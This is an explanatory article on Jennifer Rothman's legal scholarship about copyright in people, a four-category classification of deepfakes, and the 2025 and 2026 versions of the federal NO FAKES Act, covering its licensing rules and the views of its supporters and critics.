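It can be hard to know what a dead person would have wanted. Issa told the subcommittee that Elvis Presley's estate had refused to let his music appear in a film that his former wife, Priscilla, helped produce, and wondered whether Elvis would have done the same. The question of who should make such decisions would remain even if a short term for rights after death limited how long an estate could make them.

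### Copyright in people

In November, Rothman's Donald C. Brace Lecture at Fordham addressed copyright as another way people could lose control of their identities. She argued that the law has no reason to start allowing copyright in a person. Copyright exists to encourage people to create works, and people need no such encouragement to exist or develop a personality. But a digital replica of a person might qualify for copyright, as recordings already do. The visual effects company Metaphysic had already applied to register its founder's replica and proposed doing the same for clients, who included Tom Hanks.

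Such a copyright could reach beyond the replica itself because courts decide infringement by asking whether two works are substantially similar. Two works about the same person may be similar simply because the person looks or sounds the same. Rothman illustrated this with a dispute over two photographs of Michael Jordan leaping with a basketball. The Ninth Circuit found that they were not substantially similar, partly because their backgrounds and framing differed. Rothman cropped both pictures until little remained except Jordan, which removed many of the differences the court had relied on. By the same reasoning, a label that owned the copyright in Swift's voice clone might claim that her next album infringed it.

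That is still speculative. Copyright law expressly allows new recordings that imitate the sound of old ones, and the court in the Jordan case said that no photographer can monopolize a subject. Rothman acknowledged both points but warned that Congress could repeal the rule on recordings. Record companies also tested the limits of copyright in 2024, when they sued the AI music company Suno, partly because its songs contained voices resembling those of famous artists.

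Rothman had firmer evidence that copyright already gives its owners power over the people depicted in their works. Catherine Balsley, a newscaster, bought the copyright in photographs of herself at a wet T-shirt contest and used it to win a case against *Hustler*'s publisher after her privacy and publicity claims had failed. A photographer took Emily Ratajkowski's picture on the street without permission, then sued her for posting it on Instagram. In discussing the Ratajkowski case, Rothman returned to her 2010 argument that people should have more freedom to use images of themselves.

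Copyright preemption determines whether publicity law can limit this power. In *Laws v. Sony* (2006), the singer Debra Laws objected to Sony's use of her voice in a song by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J. Sony had licensed the recording, and the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law preempted her claim. Yet the same court had let the *Cheers* actors proceed with their claims over the airport robots in *Wendt v. Host* (1997).

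The cases differ because Sony used the copyrighted recording itself, so Laws was in effect trying to control a work someone else owned, whereas the robots were new figures, so the actors' claim concerned only their faces.

A digital replica has features of both *Laws* and *Wendt*. A studio might build one from footage it owns, which would help it rely on *Laws*. But if the replica gave performances that the actor never gave, the actor could cite *Wendt* to argue that the studio was using the actor's face rather than the film. Under the approach Rothman gave Congress, the result would depend on how closely the new use was related to the original and whether it misled the public. The robots in *Wendt* would probably be allowed, as she thought they should have been, because nobody would mistake them for the actors. A convincing new film performance by a replica of George Wendt would not be allowed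 unless he had agreed to it.

In a footnote to the lecture, Rothman acknowledged that her views on preemption had shifted and needed to shift further toward allowing publicity claims over replicas that people cannot tell from the real person. In the main text, she went beyond replicas and said that a record company should need further consent to reuse a vocal performance in a new context. That position is hard to reconcile with the result in *Laws* or with her 2002 argument that performers should not be able to block the later licensing of their recordings. In another footnote, she cited *Laws* as a case where copyright might still prevail, so it is unclear from the lecture whether a singer could stop an ordinary sample.

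## Classifying deepfakes and advising on new laws, 2025 to 2026

While Congress debated a federal right, states passed their own laws. The law professors Thomas Kadri and Sonja West counted 122 new deepfake laws between January 2023 and May 2025. Asked to describe the American rules at a Columbia Law School symposium on October 24, 2025, Rothman said this was nearly impossible and instead proposed a way to classify deepfakes. She published the lecture as *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman 2026).

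### Authorization and deception

Legislators usually sort deepfakes by context, with separate laws for elections, pornography and performers. Rothman thinks this produces overlapping rules that may be easier to challenge in court. In 2025 a federal court struck down a California law on election deepfakes, partly because it covered too little of the problem and discriminated by viewpoint.

Rothman's working definition of a deepfake is a depiction of a person that appears to be an authentic recording but is not. It includes voices as well as images, made with any technology, so it would seem to cover an actor in a prosthetic mask. The NO FAKES bills cover only computer-generated replicas. Rothman leaves deception out of the definition so that she can consider it separately, whereas Pennsylvania's criminal law applies only if a fake is likely to deceive a reasonable person.

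She then asks whether the person depicted authorized the deepfake, and whether it deceives the public into thinking it is an authentic recording. Without authorization, the person loses control of their identity and may suffer humiliation or lost work. Deception harms other people, including voters, shoppers and courts that rely on recordings as evidence. Most right of publicity laws deal only with authorization, so they allow a deceptive use if whoever holds the right agrees.

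### The four categories

Rothman's first category is unauthorized deepfakes, such as a fake advertisement in which Taylor Swift appeared to promote Le Creuset cookware. Viewers could wrongly believe that Swift had agreed to it. Rothman would restrict such an advertisement even if it were labeled as AI-generated, because Swift would still have lost control of her image and some viewers might still assume that she had approved it.

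Rothman would not ban every unauthorized deepfake. The Columbia symposium had opened with a demonstration that included a deepfake of Swift. Rothman said that Swift would have many potential claims over an unauthorized fake, but that the law would probably permit a nonprofit, educational one whose makers took care to say that Swift was not involved. Rothman would also allow deepfakes in political commentary and in creative stories that refer to historical events, as long as the public is not deceived. The essay does not explain how courts should apply the First Amendment in these cases, but Rothman thinks First Amendment protection is weakest when a fake is likely to pass for a real recording.

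Authorized deepfakes are the second category. In the video for "Houdini," Eminem dances with a younger version of himself, which Metaphysic made with his permission. Viewers are unlikely to think they are watching old footage, so Rothman would allow it. If an authorized deepfake did deceive the public, she would want the law to address it even though the performer consented. That goes well beyond ordinary publicity law, and what the law should require is less clear. The most obvious option is a mandatory label, though she acknowledges in a footnote that courts might strike it down as compelled speech and that it might not work well.

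The third category, deceptively-authorized deepfakes, is the essay's most original contribution. These deepfakes are legally permitted even though the person imitated did not knowingly approve the use. Rothman's main example is *Lehrman v. Lovo*. Lovo paid two voice actors for recordings after telling them the recordings were for "research purposes only." It then cloned their voices for its text-to-speech software and assured customers that they could legitimately use the results. In 2025 a federal court in New York let the actors' claims under the state's privacy and publicity statute go forward, in one of the first decisions to apply that law to voice clones.

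The case is an imperfect example because, as Rothman notes, it could also count as unauthorized. The actors never agreed to the commercial clones, and the court did not treat their consent to the recordings as settling the dispute. The case belongs in the third category only if something else, such as a copyright in the recordings, gave Lovo a legal right to reuse them. Clearer examples would be a parent who licenses a child's replica for profit, or a social media company that relies on terms of service its users never read.

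The category's name can also be confusing, because a replica can mislead an audience about whether it is a real recording or about whether the person shown approved it. A clear notice that the replica is artificial can prevent the first mistake without preventing the second. Rothman's test for public deception is mainly about authenticity, but this category depends on what the person knew and agreed to.

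Finally, fictional deepfakes show people who do not exist. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actor," appeared in short, realistic clips in 2025. Norwood fits awkwardly within Rothman's definition, which seems to assume a real person whose recording someone could fake. Because there is no real person to give permission, the only issue is whether audiences are deceived. Rothman would generally allow the performances if their artificial origin was disclosed or obvious, and regulate them if audiences were likely to believe Norwood was real.

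Rothman does not see competition with human actors as a reason to restrict synthetic performers. Actors already have to accept losing work to reality television and animation, and she would leave it to their unions to negotiate for more human roles. She cautions, however, that using real performances to train a synthetic performer may violate someone's rights, a question that has come up about Norwood. A character that looks too much like a real person could also lead to an ordinary publicity claim.

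### The 2025 NO FAKES bill

Members of both houses of Congress introduced a new version of the NO FAKES Act in April 2025. Rothman criticized it that August in her Regulatory Review article *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision*. She welcomed its ban on transferring the new right during a person's lifetime but thought its licensing rules could lead to much the same loss of control.

Under the 2025 bill, an agency that a college athlete had hired to manage her name and image could, as her "authorized representative," license her digital replica for up to ten years without telling her. The license would need a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, but Rothman asked whether "in audio-visual works" would be specific enough. If it was, the buyer might put the athlete's replica in a pornographic film, which would count as authorized under the bill even though she knew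 nothing about it.

After the license ended, the buyer could keep using replicas made during its ten-year term. Rothman also warned that copyright in those replicas might interfere with later ones, a problem she had raised in her "Copyrighting People" lecture.

The bill was stricter about minors. According to PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2025*, their licenses could last no more than five years, ended at age 18 and needed court approval. Rothman still saw a risk that a broader contract signed by a parent could let a representative keep approving uses after the child grew up, and that companies could go on using replicas they had already made.

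She suggested several changes:

- only the person depicted should be able to approve a license;
- the license should describe each use in detail, or give the person a chance to review and approve it later;
- the person should have a lawyer;
- intimate images should need the person's own specific consent.

The last change was meant to protect the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that helps people get such images removed from online platforms. Rothman feared that a broad license under NO FAKES could make some of those images lawful.

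In *Reframing Deepfakes*, Rothman also objected that the bill did nothing about public deception and might encourage more of it by creating a market for licensed replicas. This is a good criticism of how the bill treats licensed replicas, but it understates what the bill would do about unlicensed ones. A fake Swift advertisement would violate the new right because Swift had not authorized it, and removing it would also protect the public.

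Her warning about state law is harder to answer. The bill would have left in place state laws "regarding a digital replica" that existed on January 2, 2025, and Rothman thought it unclear which laws that phrase covered. Many older privacy and publicity laws apply to digital replicas without mentioning them. Tennessee's 2024 statute, which does mention them, makes rights in a person's voice and likeness freely assignable. A singer might therefore be able to transfer her Tennessee right but not her federal one, which would make the identity thicket worse.

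### What changed in 2026

Senators introduced another version of the NO FAKES Act, S. 4591, on May 20, 2026. It added a way for users to contest removals, an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and technical fixes for music streaming, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, IPWatchdog reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). The committee's amended text, *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also changed who can sign a license.

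| | 2025 bill | Committee's 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs for a living adult | The person or an authorized representative | The person |
| Longest license for an adult | 10 years | 10 years |
| Description of uses | "Reasonably specific" | "Reasonably specific" |
| Minors | 5 years at most, ending at 18, with court approval | The same; a representative may still sign |
| Existing replicas after a license ends | Use may continue | Use may continue within the license's terms |
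| Licensed replicas that deceive the public | No general rule | No general rule |

The signature rule would stop the athlete's agency from licensing her replica without her knowledge, but the agency could still give her a broadly worded license to sign along with many other papers. The rule does not apply to licenses governed by a union agreement that addresses digital replicas. Rothman had asked for personal approval in 2025, but the bill does not give a reason for the change, so her article may or may not have prompted it.

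The committee also barred involuntary transfers through bankruptcy, court orders and similar processes. A creditor therefore could not take over a living debtor's federal right, the way the Goldman family had tried to take over O.J. Simpson's right of publicity.

Under the 2026 text, liability still depends mainly on whether someone authorized the replica, rather than on whether it deceives people. A disclaimer is no defense, so an unauthorized replica can break the law even if it is clearly labeled. Licensed replicas are allowed even when they fool everybody. Deception does matter for documentaries and biographical works, which lose their exemption if they give the false impression that the person took part.

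Another addition would protect the makers of synthetic performers like Norwood from liability for a purely coincidental resemblance to a real person who is not publicly known, or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value. An actress with an established career could still sue.

Rights after death would still last ten years, with five-year renewals up to a limit of 70 years if someone keeps using the person's voice or likeness publicly. Rothman had repeated her objection to such extensions in 2025. Under the committee's text, a recording or film that remains on sale counts as public use. A film star's heirs could therefore renew the right without licensing any replicas, which would reduce the pressure on them to license one. An ordinary family would usually have no film or recording to rely on, so the famous would still have an advantage in renewing their rights.

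The bill has not become law. At the June committee meeting, Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and Democrat Alex Padilla noted the obligations it places on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz blocked the bill on September 30. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

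### Supporters and critics

The record industry, SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies such as CAA have backed the NO FAKES Act. Mitch Glazier, who heads the record industry's trade association, cited a figure that 92 percent of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes, but that doesn't show that they support the act.

The best argument for the bill is its practical benefit to performers and their agents, who would have one federal claim to rely on, with damages of at least $5,000 for each work and attorney's fees if they won. The bill also treats the new right as intellectual property, so Section 230 would not block these claims. Platforms that host users' uploads would have to remove an unauthorized replica after receiving a valid notice, and then remove later copies that match it, or risk liability. This would only partly help someone like Lainey Wilson, whose team kept finding new fake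 advertisements, because a newly generated advertisement would not match the old one and would need another notice.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw the 2025 bill's removal system as a threat to lawful speech. It objected to automatic filtering, liability for some of the tools that make replicas, and how easily an accuser could identify a poster. The 2026 text addresses some of these objections by letting users contest removals and penalizing knowingly false notices. But users who contest a removal must provide a notarized signature, which would discourage anonymous critics. A court clerk would still have to order a platform to identify a user if the accuser's paperwork was in order.

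Rothman left most of these speech issues aside in her August article because others were already pressing them in Congress. She objected instead that the bill would permit too many deceptive replicas once somebody had signed a license. The two criticisms are compatible but call for different amendments. The athlete whose agency had licensed her replica would need stricter licensing rules, while a parodist whose video a platform had wrongly removed would need better protection for parody.

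The film industry is mainly concerned with how likeness rules affect movies. Benjamin Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, spoke on the same symposium panel as Rothman. In the title of his article in the symposium issue, Binker Cosen, Rothman and colleagues' *Deepfakes* (2026), he calls the spread of these rules from merchandise to expressive works "potentially worrisome." A studio making a film about a historical figure would not want to have to get the family's permission for every digital likeness.

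Rothman would give the studio some freedom, as long as the audience understood what it was seeing. She is less sympathetic when a replica takes the place of a performer's own work. In her essay, she cites a judge's worry, from a case about athletes in video games, that a studio might put Tom Cruise in a new *Mission: Impossible* film without hiring him. A label would keep that film from deceiving audiences, but Cruise would still have lost the job, so Rothman's test for authorization would matter more than her test for deception.

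### Advising on state law

Rothman also works on two projects that could influence state law whether or not Congress acts. One is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Defamation and Privacy*, on which she is an adviser. The institute is a private organization of judges, lawyers and law professors. Its Restatements summarize and clarify judge-made law, and courts often cite them but do not have to follow them. Scholars known as reporters write the drafts, advisers comment on them, and the institute's council and members must approve the final text.

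The existing Restatement, from 1977, treats the right of publicity and the appropriation tort as the same claim, much as Rothman does. She still cited it in *Reframing Deepfakes*. A new Restatement could affect how courts define the claim but could not repeal a statute like Tennessee's.

Rothman is the Reporter for a Uniform Law Commission study of name, image and likeness rights. The commission, whose members the states appoint, drafts model laws that take effect only where a legislature adopts them. A reporter does research and drafting for a committee of commissioners, who make the decisions. Rothman described her task as considering whether to draft a uniform law that would reduce the differences among state laws. The project was still at the study stage when the essay was published in 2026.

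In an earlier commission project, one committee studied both election-related and sexual deepfakes and reported in 2024. By that December, the drafting committee had narrowed the project to nonconsensual pornography. A law on name, image and likeness rights would have to deal with a wider range of disagreements, including whether people can transfer those rights at all.
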